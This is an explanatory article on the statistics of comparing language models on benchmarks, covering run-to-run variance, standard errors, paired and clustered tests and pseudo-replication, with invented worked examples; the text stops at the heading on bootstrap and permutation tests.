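# Testing whether one language model beats another on a benchmark: repeated runs, mixed-effects models and one-tailed tests

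## What a benchmark score estimates and what a significance test says about it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with a rule for scoring the answers, that developers use to measure and compare language models. A question can be a multiple-choice item, a mathematics problem, or an agentic task in which the model uses tools over many steps, for example to repair a bug in a code repository. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model gets right. A run is one complete pass of a model through the benchmark with fresh randomness. Two runs of the same model rarely produce the same score, so when one model finishes a few points ahead of another, some or all of the lead may be luck. A significance test measures how easily luck could produce a lead of that size.

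Suppose models A and B each take a 200-question benchmark five times (the numbers are invented). A scores 62.5%, 58.0%, 60.5%, 57.0% and 62.0%. B scores 59.0%, 53.5%, 56.5%, 55.0% and 58.5%. The averages are 60.0% and 56.5%, so A leads by 3.5 points, or seven questions. But someone who ran each model only once would have seen one of 25 possible pairs of scores, and B is ahead in four of them.

### Why two runs differ

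A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can lead to different reasoning and a different final answer. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most probable one. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token, which should make every run identical.

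Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that a model will give the same output each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the same prompt sent 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The main cause is that a server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size slightly changes the rounding in the arithmetic.

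How much scores vary between runs depends heavily on the benchmark. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives results for three runs of each model with only the random seed changed. Almost 90% of the scores varied by less than a point, but on one benchmark of 100 questions the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a run from the average) reached 4.2 points. Agents vary more than most of those scores did. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software tasks, and the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times on a single machine-learning task. When they compared two combinations using three runs of each, the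 weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

### From a score to a test

A's score of 60.0% is an estimate of its expected score, the average it would approach if we repeated the test indefinitely. The true gap between A and B is the difference between their expected scores, and nobody observes it directly.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, due to chance. For the mean of *n* independent scores with standard deviation *s*, it is

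SE = *s* / √*n*

Subtracting B's average over its five runs from A's on each question gives 200 differences. If their standard deviation is 0.354, the standard error of A's lead is 0.354 / √200 = 0.025, or 2.5 points. The sample size *n* is 200, although each model gave 1,000 answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling all the answers, because several answers to one question are not independent draws.

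A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −1.4 to 8.4 points. It contains the values of the true gap that fit the data reasonably well. If the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value, so the percentage describes the method and not this particular interval. The width depends heavily on the number of questions. In Miller's fictional comparison, the interval for a 2.5-point gap on a benchmark of 5,000 questions excludes zero, while the interval for a 3.1-point gap on one of 164 questions includes it.

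The test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the true gap is zero. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were true. A's lead is 1.4 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.16, counting gaps in either direction. The analyst calls a result statistically significant if its p-value is at or below a level chosen in advance, usually 0.05, so A's lead is not significant.

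A test can go wrong in two ways. A false positive, or Type I error, is finding a difference between models that are equal, and the significance level is the long-run rate of such errors the analyst accepts. A false negative, or Type II error, is failing to find a difference that exists. Power is the probability of finding a true gap of a given size, and it is low in the example. If A's true lead were 3.5 points, a test with a standard error of 2.5 points would detect it about 29% of the time, so a non-significant result was likely even if A is the better model.

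This vocabulary is awkward partly for historical reasons. Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as a measure of evidence in a particular case, while Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule with a known error rate over many uses (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*). Modern practice mixes the two, which leads people to read the p-value of one experiment as if it were an error rate.

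### What a p-value is not

The p-value of 0.16 is calculated by assuming that A and B are equally good and that chance alone produced the lead. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that it therefore cannot also be the probability that this assumption is true, though people often describe it as the probability that luck produced the lead. An analyst who wants the probability that A is better needs a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a prior judgement of how plausible different gaps are. Williams (2026) recommends this approach in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, largely because of the problems with p-values. The analyst must then choose and defend the prior.

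A large p-value does not show that two models are equal. In the example, the best estimate of the gap is still 3.5 points, and the interval extends to 8.4. A small gap can also produce a small p-value. With 100,000 questions of the same kind, the standard error would be about 0.1 points, so a lead of half a point would be highly significant but probably of no interest to anyone choosing a model. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's official position, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) also warn against basing a decision only on whether the p-value falls below a threshold.

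Greenland and colleagues also warn that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it, including the assumption that nobody used the results to decide which ones to present. If A's developer made ten runs and published the best five, a small p-value might reflect only that selection.

Statisticians already know all this, but the misreadings persist. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misunderstandings in every group. Showing people estimates with confidence intervals instead of p-values removed some errors, but many remained.

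### Two meanings of "A beats B"

So far, "chance" has covered both which answers the models happened to give and which questions happened to be in the benchmark. Whether to count the choice of questions as chance depends on what the analyst wants to know.

*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of a technical publication by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explicitly distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, so "A beats B" means that A would come out ahead on these 200 questions if both models could answer them over and over. Generalized accuracy is a model's performance across the wider population of similar questions, so "A beats B" means that A would come out ahead across that whole population. This second claim carries more uncertainty because it also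 covers questions the models weren't asked.

In the example, the 2.5-point standard error belongs to generalized accuracy, because it comes from differences between questions as well as from the randomness of the answers. For benchmark accuracy only the randomness of the answers counts, and the scatter of the ten run scores puts that standard error at 1.5 points. The same lead then gives two different verdicts:

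| | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| What the claim covers | these 200 questions | all questions like these |
| What counts as chance | the answers | the answers and the choice of questions |
| Standard error of the 3.5-point lead | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.6 to 6.4 points | −1.4 to 8.4 points |
| p-value | 0.02 | 0.16 |

These p-values treat the standard errors as exactly known, which makes them too small when there are only five runs. A is significantly better on this benchmark, but we can't conclude from these data that it is better at this kind of question. The same pattern occurs with real models. NIST tested 22 of them on three benchmarks and notes, in its results for the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

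The two columns would still differ with unlimited runs. The 1.5 points would shrink to zero, but the 2.5 would fall only to 2.0, because the benchmark would still contain only these 200 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with no randomness in the models' answers. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions. But a fresh draw of 100 questions would typically move either count by about five, so a lead of two is very weak evidence of greater ability.

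The method of calculation therefore has to match the claim. The standard deviation across a few runs, which *Jais 3* reports, measures only the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. NIST finds the textbook formula with one score per question valid for generalized accuracy, but that formula makes the intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide.

Wang thinks the narrow target is appropriate only where the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with published questions or an attempt on famous open problems. NIST lets evaluators choose the target but asks them to state it. Wang's view seems closer to how people use scores, since hardly anyone who reads that A beat B at mathematics cares about those 200 problems. However, generalized accuracy treats the questions as a random draw from a larger population, which Miller describes as hypothetical and unseen, whereas benchmark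 developers write, collect and filter their questions by hand. If the resulting sample is unrepresentative, the wider interval is centred on the wrong value, and the formula does not reveal the error.

### How evaluation came to borrow from experimental statistics

Machine learning had a literature on statistical comparison well before language models, which Williams traces back to the 1990s, but little of it reached the people who run benchmarks. The current work usually starts from Miller's paper of November 2024, which argued that evaluations are experiments and applied the standard tools for analysing experiments, including standard errors, paired comparisons and power calculations. Anthropic, where Miller worked, published a plain-language summary, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which framed the question as whether the winning model had simply been lucky in the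 choice of questions. In 2025, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reanalysed a recent paper as a tutorial in basic statistics. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) objected in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual standard-error methods estimate uncertainty inadequately on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, which would include the one in the example. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposed the intraclass correlation as a measure of consistency for agents, and in December 2025 Wang published measurements of both kinds of chance across a very large number of model pairs. Bjarnason and colleagues published their repeated-run experiments in February 2026. In the same month, the NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), added mixed models, a kind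 of regression long established in other fields. By September, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took it as given that a single run is not enough. Practice has changed more slowly, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 conference post, describes the tools as already available but unevenly adopted.

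## Where the variation between scores comes from

More runs reduce only the part of A's 2.5-point standard error that comes from randomness in its answers, so it helps to know how large that part is before paying for more runs.

Take one model first. On each question it has an expected score, the share of attempts it would get right if it answered that question indefinitely. Some questions are harder than others, and the variance of the expected scores across questions is the question variance. Repeated answers to the same question also differ, and that variance, averaged over all the questions, is the sampling variance. By the law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, the two add up to the variance of a single answer to a randomly chosen question. If answers score 1 or 0, *u* is the expected score on a question and *p* is the average of *u*, then

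*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *u* + average of *u*(1 − *u*)

For model A, with *p* = 0.60, the total variance is 0.24 however it splits between question variance and sampling variance. If A always solved the same 120 questions and always failed the other 80, all of it would be question variance, and every run would score exactly 60%. If A had a 60% chance of solving each question, all of it would be sampling variance, but real models fall between these two cases.

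A trivial random difference can decide whether an agent succeeds at a task. Bjarnason and colleagues traced two runs of the same agent on one programming task at temperature zero. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", which led to different search commands. The first run put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded. For another of their agents, the median point at which two runs diverged was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature zero, so the lower temperature only delayed the divergence.

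### The variance of the gap

When we compare two models, the relevant question variance is w, the variance across questions of the gap between their expected scores. It is usually much smaller than either model's own question variance, because a hard question lowers both scores and the shared difficulty cancels when we subtract one from the other.

There is also a third component. Something may raise or lower all the scores in a run together, for example a server setting that changed overnight. That is run-level variance, written t. The score of a model on one question in one run is then the sum of four parts:

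score = the model's expected score over all such questions + its deviation on this question + the shift of this run + the randomness of this answer

Now average over n questions and R runs, and subtract B's average from A's. The variance of each part shrinks in proportion to the number of independent draws in its average. The same n questions return in every run, so the question deviations contribute w/n, however many runs there are. Each model has R run shifts, which contribute (tA + tB)/R. Each model also gives nR answers, and with sampling variances sA and sB these contribute (sA + sB)/(nR). The sum is

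Var(A − B) = (w + (sA + sB)/R)/n + (tA + tB)/R

and the standard error is its square root. The formula assumes that the parts are independent of one another, and that A's run shifts have nothing in common with B's.

The 2.5-point standard error corresponds to w = 0.08 and a combined sampling variance of 0.225, which is more variation than most real pairs of models show. From here on, the example uses w = 0.04, sA = sB = 0.10 and no run-level variance. The scores, the 200 questions and the five runs stay the same. The variance is then (0.04 + 0.20/5)/200 = 0.0004, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points. A's lead of 3.5 points is now 1.75 standard errors instead of 1.4.

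| Source of variation | Variance | Divided by | Contribution (squared points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question variance of the gap | 0.04 | 200 questions | 2.0 |
| Sampling variance, A and B together | 0.20 | 1,000 answers per model | 2.0 |
| Run-level variance, if each model's runs shift by a standard deviation of 2 points | 0.0008 | 5 runs | 1.6 |

The first two rows add up to 4.0, whose square root is the standard error of 2.0 points. If the third row applied as well, the total would be 5.6 and the standard error 2.4 points. Adding questions would not reduce the third row, so with only five runs, even a million questions would leave a standard error of about 1.3 points.

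An analyst has to estimate these components from the answers. If a model gets a question right in four of five runs, the estimated sampling variance on that question is 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.20, where the factor 5/4 corrects for the small number of runs. Averaging these estimates over the questions gives s. To estimate w, the analyst takes the variance of the 200 paired differences, 0.08 in the example, and subtracts the 0.04 of sampling variance that remains in averages of five answers. When Wang left out this subtraction, using five answers per question from a mathematics benchmark, the estimate of question variance was off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions.

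### How large the components are

Wang's study is the largest measurement of these components. Wang compared every pair of models on the same questions, with more than 100,000 pairs across many benchmarks, and estimated the variance of each gap in score. For MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers from each model to each question, enough to separate question variance from sampling variance. For the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the public leaderboard had only one answer per task from each model, so Wang could measure only their total. The plots leave out pairs more than five standard errors apart, where the better model is clear.

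Sampling variance was usually larger than the question variance of the gap. On MATH500, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half the standard error due to answers. For two versions of a model trained from the same checkpoint and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about a sixth. Wang attributes this to language models learning from similar data by similar methods, which tends to make the same questions hard for models of similar overall ability. If so, repeated runs can remove most of the uncertainty in a comparison based on one run per model.

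This applies only to gaps between two models' scores. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines*, Messing (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance of an average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to differences between questions. The two results are compatible because variation in question difficulty fully affects a single score but largely cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's.

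Wang also found that, with one answer per question, the total variance of the gap is roughly *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy of one of the models. This is about half the variance for two unrelated models. The standard error of the gap is therefore about the same as that of one model's score. The example follows this rule, since its total is 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.24, which is 0.60 × 0.40. With a single run of each model, the standard error would be 3.5 points, equal to A's lead.

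A reader can apply this to a published table using only the score and the number of questions. If a model scores 60% on 500 questions, another model's score from a single run must differ by about 4.3 points for the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors.

It is less clear why the rule works so well. Wang derives it by assuming that both models have the same expected score on every question, and that these expected scores follow a beta distribution (a family of curves for proportions) with most questions close to 0% or 100%. The sampling variance alone is then *p*(1 − *p*). But these assumptions make w zero, and the rule also held in a case where w was large.

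That case was CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about short programs, which Wang analysed at two temperatures. The sampling variance was larger at 0.8 and the question variance at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. A low temperature makes a model more consistently right or wrong on each question, which moves variance from the answers to the questions. Lowering the temperature therefore makes repeated runs agree more closely, but it doesn't make the measured gap between models a better estimate of the gap across the wider population of questions. Wang mentions answers with written-out reasoning as an exception and says the low-temperature pattern needs more data.

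The gaps between models also vary more than the rule predicts when the models score close to chance on a test where guessing is possible, as weak models do on MMLU. Two results on SWE-bench Verified did not fit the curve because one system used a deterministic filter instead of drawing a new answer. All the data come from benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, and Wang did not correct for groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage. The rule is good enough for reading a leaderboard, but it is better to estimate the components directly when the individual answers are available.

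### A run of independent answers has no luck of its own

It is tempting to think of good runs and bad runs, as if something about the run lifted all its answers. If the software samples every answer independently, nothing does. The run in which A scored 62.5% simply contained more lucky answers than the run in which it scored 57.0%. The spread of run scores is then just sampling variance averaged over the questions, with standard deviation √(s/n). In the example this is √(0.10/200), or 2.2 points. A's five scores have a standard deviation of 2.4 points and B's have 2.3, so there is nothing left for a shared shift to explain. (Five runs cannot rule one out either. A run-level standard deviation of 2 points would raise the expected spread only to 3.0.)

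Scores can vary between runs even if nothing affects a run as a whole, because the answers to individual tasks can vary independently. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points over ten runs on 500 tasks. Independent answers alone can produce a standard deviation of up to √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500), where *p* is the average share of tasks solved. The largest measured value, 1.8 points, belongs to an agent that solved 22.3% of the tasks, for which that limit is 1.9 points.

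For two of the agents, the study also reports how many tasks each would solve five times out of five, which allows a closer check. If the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, independent sampling predicts spreads of about 1.4 and 1.2 points, and the measured spreads were 1.5 and 1.1. Runs of these agents differ a lot, but there is no sign that anything raised or lowered results across a whole run.

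Independence also lets the analyst estimate the spread much more precisely. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, Wang estimated it from the five run averages and then from the answers to each question. The first estimate had about 500 times the variance of the second. The second method fails if the answers in a run share a cause, because it cannot detect the variation they share. Comparing the two estimates therefore checks for run-level variance, although the check is weak with few runs. A mixed model with random effects for runs makes the same comparison formally.

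### What can move a whole run

Scores that shift together must have a common cause. Researchers have measured several causes, and their effects range from negligible to larger than most gaps on a leaderboard.

Training the same model again with a different random seed can change its score. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They trained it three times with the same data and settings, changing only the seed, which controls the order of the data and the starting values of the added weights. On 1,000 questions, always taking the most probable token, the three versions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The weakest version differed systematically from the others, rather than just being unlucky on individual questions. 41% of its responses lacked the requested answer line, against 10% and 3% for the others,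 and its logic score was about 20 points lower.

The standard deviation across the three runs is 4.4 points, but so few runs give an imprecise estimate, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The paper compares the 7.7-point range with a margin of ±3.4 points for the choice of questions, and concludes that training variation is roughly twice as large. However, a range and a margin of error are not comparable. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the matching standard error is 1.7 points, and the ratio of the standard deviation to it is closer to two and a half.

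Scores varied far less across other training runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with the order of the data fixed, but was relatively stable on the HellaSwag benchmark. Wang also compared pairs of training seeds and found significant gaps more often than chance would produce on one benchmark and less often on HellaSwag. Figures from one of these studies may not hold for another model or benchmark.

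The training seed does not matter for many comparisons. A customer choosing between A and B, for example, will get those two trained models, whose seeds are already fixed. Variation from the seed belongs in t when the claim is about how models are trained, for example that one training method produces better models than another. R then has to be the number of separately trained models, because running the same model again does not reduce the uncertainty from the seed.

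**Changes behind an endpoint.** Most evaluators reach a model through an endpoint, an address on a company's servers, and cannot see what runs there. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, the chance of a change during a week-long evaluation is less than 2%. The risk is much greater when comparing today's score with one from last year. The study did not measure how much these changes would affect a benchmark score.

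Performance may also rise and fall over time without a lasting change. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the resulting series, with a swing of 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chauvin and colleagues monitored the same version over that period and detected no change, but their method is designed to detect abrupt, lasting jumps.

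The 20.3% is a share of the variance of ten-answer averages, and averaging had already removed most of the sampling variance. As a share of the variance of single answers, it would be nearer 2%. The authors also picked out the significant rhythms in the same data they used to measure them, which tends to exaggerate the rhythms' size. The data cover only one problem, so they can't show whether scores on all the problems in a benchmark would rise and fall together.

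Limits on the machines that agents work on affect their scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest setting to 0.5% with no limits, and the score rose by 6 points. Up to three times the recommended resources, extra memory mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway, and the score stayed within the noise. Beyond that, it let the agent solve tasks by methods that were impossible with less. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

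*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports a similar effect on the same Terminal-Bench version. Removing the time and memory limits raised scores by 5 to 10 points, mostly because a handful of tasks stopped timing out. Slow responses from the model's server and many tasks sharing one network connection also used up the agent's time. Both are plausible sources of true run-level variance because they differ from one evening to the next. Anthropic's engineers noticed pass rates changing with the time of day but had not measured the effect.

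*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excludes about 27% of its Terminal-Bench trials because they ended in crashes, login errors or similar faults. This is reasonable if faults occur at random, but if harder tasks crash more often, excluding those trials shifts the mix toward easier tasks.

Repeating a single task cannot show which kind of variance is present. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran agents on four scientific tasks under many combinations of settings, with five runs of each and time limits of 5 to 20 minutes. In 42% of the combinations, the agent finished in some runs and not in others. Because each run contains only one task, these data cannot distinguish an unlucky choice of method from a slow server.

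Many benchmarks use another language model to grade the answers, and the choice of judge affects every score. Messing had three judge models grade 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Overall differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements about particular responses made up another 16.7%. Repeated sampling contributed less than 0.5%. Adding questions doesn't reduce the variance from overall differences between judges, so a confidence interval that ignores the choice of judge becomes more misleading as the benchmark grows.

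A judge can also change without notice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o evaluated another agent's behaviour. In May 2026, GPT-4o's preferences strongly influenced the agent in all eight repetitions. In June, the same protocol produced an effect of exactly zero in all eight. After checking the protocol and the version name, the authors attribute the change to a silent model update. A software fault could also produce eight exact zeros, and this is a single case.

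### When a shared cause becomes variance

Such a cause belongs in t only if it changes from run to run. If the server is slow on some evenings and fast on others, and each run happens on a different evening, the runs have independent shifts and their average becomes more precise as R grows. If all five runs happen on the same slow evening, they share one shift. The five scores will then agree closely but all be too low, and dividing by R will make the standard error too small.

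A cause that affects A and B alike distorts the comparison less. A strict judge that takes two points off both models leaves the gap unchanged, and running A and B side by side on the same evenings removes much of the effect of server load. In these cases the formula above overstates the uncertainty in the gap, because it treats the two models' shifts as unrelated.

Often, though, the set-up affects models differently. Anthropic's engineers describe a task on which some models begin by installing large software packages, which fails under a tight memory limit, while others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. *MARO* (2026), by Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, reports that a question-answering system scored 0.060 higher than a simpler one on a two-point correctness scale when the judge was given a record of the system's work, and 0.010 lower when the judge was given only the answers.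 Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, and the second grading also changed which sources the judge could see and which endpoint served it, so the record may not explain the change. More runs under the first set-up would not have revealed the second result.

### What the spread of run averages leaves out

The spread of a few run averages reflects only the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. In the four-part sum, the deviation on each question is the same in every run, so it raises or lowers all the run averages equally. For A and B, with the stated component values, the spread gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 points for generalized accuracy, so it leaves out half the variance.

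The omission is worst when the runs agree closely. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured, using one model run with three seeds at temperature zero. It warns against using these figures to judge whether two models differ, and gives separate intervals based on the questions. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals on the same grounds. Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks. With 100 tasks and w = 0.04, the choice of tasks alone would give a standard error of 2 points.

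Calculating the standard error from the paired differences between the models on each question has the opposite weakness. A shift in a whole run's scores adds the same amount to every paired difference and doesn't change their spread, so this method misses it. If the run shifts in the example had a standard deviation of 2 points for each model, the method would still give a standard error of 2.0 points, when the correct figure is 2.4.

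## Comparing two models question by question, without a mixed model

If nothing raises or lowers the scores across a whole run, an analyst can test A's lead using only the 200 paired differences and do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet.

For each question, average A's five scores, average B's five scores and subtract. If A solves a question in four of its five runs and B solves it in two, the paired difference is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The 200 differences average 0.035, which is the 3.5-point lead again. Miller gives the standard error of that average as

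SE(paired) = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) ] / √n

where dᵢ is the paired difference on question i, d̄ is the average of the differences, n is the number of questions, and Σ means adding up over all of them. The first square root is the standard deviation of the differences. It is 0.283 in the example, and dividing by √200 gives 0.020, or 2.0 points. The test statistic is the lead measured in standard errors:

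z = d̄ / SE = 3.5 / 2.0 = 1.75

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent values follows a bell-shaped normal distribution almost regardless of how the values themselves are distributed. A normal distribution has 8.0% of its area more than 1.75 standard errors from the centre, so the two-tailed p-value is 0.080. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 7.4 points. A's lead just misses significance at the 0.05 level. (A one-tailed test would halve the p-value, but it needs its own justification.)

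The formula has no separate term for the number of runs because the variance of the paired differences already reflects it. Averaging five answers per model cut that variance from 0.24 to 0.08.

### What pairing saves

An analyst who has only the two scores and their standard errors has to treat the models as if they had taken different tests:

SE(unpaired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

A's score has a standard error of 2.83 points and B's 2.88, which gives 4.0 for the gap, twice the paired figure. The lead is then less than one standard error, with a p-value of 0.39. The two formulas differ by one term:

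SE(paired)² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B

Here r is the correlation between the two models' average scores across questions, about 0.75 in the example. If the two standard errors are equal, pairing cuts the variance by the fraction r. Miller reports a cut of one third for a correlation of 0.5, but the paper's own formula gives one half. Pairing would increase the standard error if the correlation were negative, which is unlikely for language models.

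Wang shows how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. For two models that score around 50%, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces that to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 for typical pairs of models. Wang also compared two versions of a model during training, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. With the tasks paired, the lead was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

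A paired test requires each model's score on every question, which developers often do not publish. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed nine models' MMLU results with an unpaired test because only the total scores were available. Some gaps that are not significant in an unpaired test would probably be significant in a paired test on the individual answers.

### Pseudo-replication

The standard error of model A's generalized accuracy is 2.83 points, because five answers to one question tell us about only one question. Using all 1,000 of A's answers as the sample size would give √(0.24/1,000), or 1.55 points, where 0.24 is the variance of a single answer. This mistake is called pseudo-replication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, traces the term to Hurlbert, who used it for pooling repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they came from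 separate units.

The size of the error depends on how closely repeated answers agree. Survey statisticians calculate it with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between questions. For model A, ρ is 0.14/0.24 = 0.58, so the design effect is 3.3. A's 1,000 answers are worth about 300 answers to 300 different questions.

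For the gap between two models, an analyst can make two mistakes at once, and they work in opposite directions:

| Standard error of the 3.5-point lead | Ignoring the pairing | Pairing by question |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers per model, treated as independent | 2.20 points (p = 0.11) | 1.55 points (p = 0.02) |
| 200 question averages per model | 4.0 points (p = 0.39) | 2.0 points (p = 0.08) |

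Ignoring both repetition and pairing gives a standard error of 2.20 points, close to the correct 2.0, but only because two errors happen to nearly cancel in this example. Pseudo-replication makes the standard error too small, and ignoring the pairing makes it too large. The mistake in the upper right cell is the dangerous one, because an analyst who knows that paired tests are better, but treats the 1,000 pairs of answers as independent, would report a significant lead.

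More runs make this worse. If A and B had equal generalized accuracy, the test in the upper right cell would give a false positive about 13% of the time with five runs and about 52% of the time with 50 runs. The pooled standard error shrinks towards zero as answers accumulate, but the true standard error cannot fall below 1.4 points with 200 questions.

The remedy is to reduce each independent unit to one number before testing. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering students, recommends this with an example from network simulation, where a million data packets from one run count as a single observation. The unit in that example is the run. A test of generalized accuracy should use the question as its unit instead, because run averages can support claims only about benchmark accuracy.

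### Questions that come in groups

Averaging removes the dependence between answers to the same question, but the questions may depend on one another. Several may be about the same passage, or come from the same template with different numbers. If A happens to handle one passage better than B, it will do better on all the questions about that passage.

Miller handles this with a clustered standard error, where a cluster is a group of related questions:

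SE(paired, clustered) = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² ]

Here d_ic is the paired difference on question i in cluster c, and n is still the total number of questions. The formula adds up the questions' deviations from the average difference within each cluster, squares each total, then sums the squares over all clusters. (Miller equivalently writes each squared total as a sum of products over pairs of questions.) Unrelated deviations within a cluster largely cancel, so their total stays small, but deviations that all have the same sign produce a large total and therefore a large standard error. With one question per cluster, the formula reduces to the ordinary paired one, apart from a negligible difference between n and n − 1.

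Suppose the 200 questions came from 40 passages with five questions each, and the paired differences within a passage had a correlation of 0.25. The design effect would be 2, so the standard error would rise from 2.0 to 2.8 points and the p-value from 0.08 to 0.22.

Clustering can increase the standard error substantially on real benchmarks. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. The ratio of clustered to ordinary standard error was 1.9 on MGSM, which asks each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, and only 1.1 on the reading test RACE-H. These figures are for single models' scores, and the increase is probably smaller for the gap between two models, because shared difficulty partly cancels.

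Clustered methods are unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school problem from a template. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates raised that share only to 85%. In a similar experiment with 40 SWE-bench tasks from two code repositories, 53% of the intervals made by resampling whole repositories contained the true score. With one repository, none did, because there was no other repository to resample.

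A benchmark with so few sources cannot show how much they differ, so Qiu estimated the correlation from other data (different problems or earlier systems' published results) and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly. This brought coverage for the concentrated samples back to 93–98%. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for the clustered formula. By that standard, the 12 repositories behind SWE-bench Verified are too few, although tasks from the same repository are only weakly correlated there.

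### Bootstrap and permutation tests

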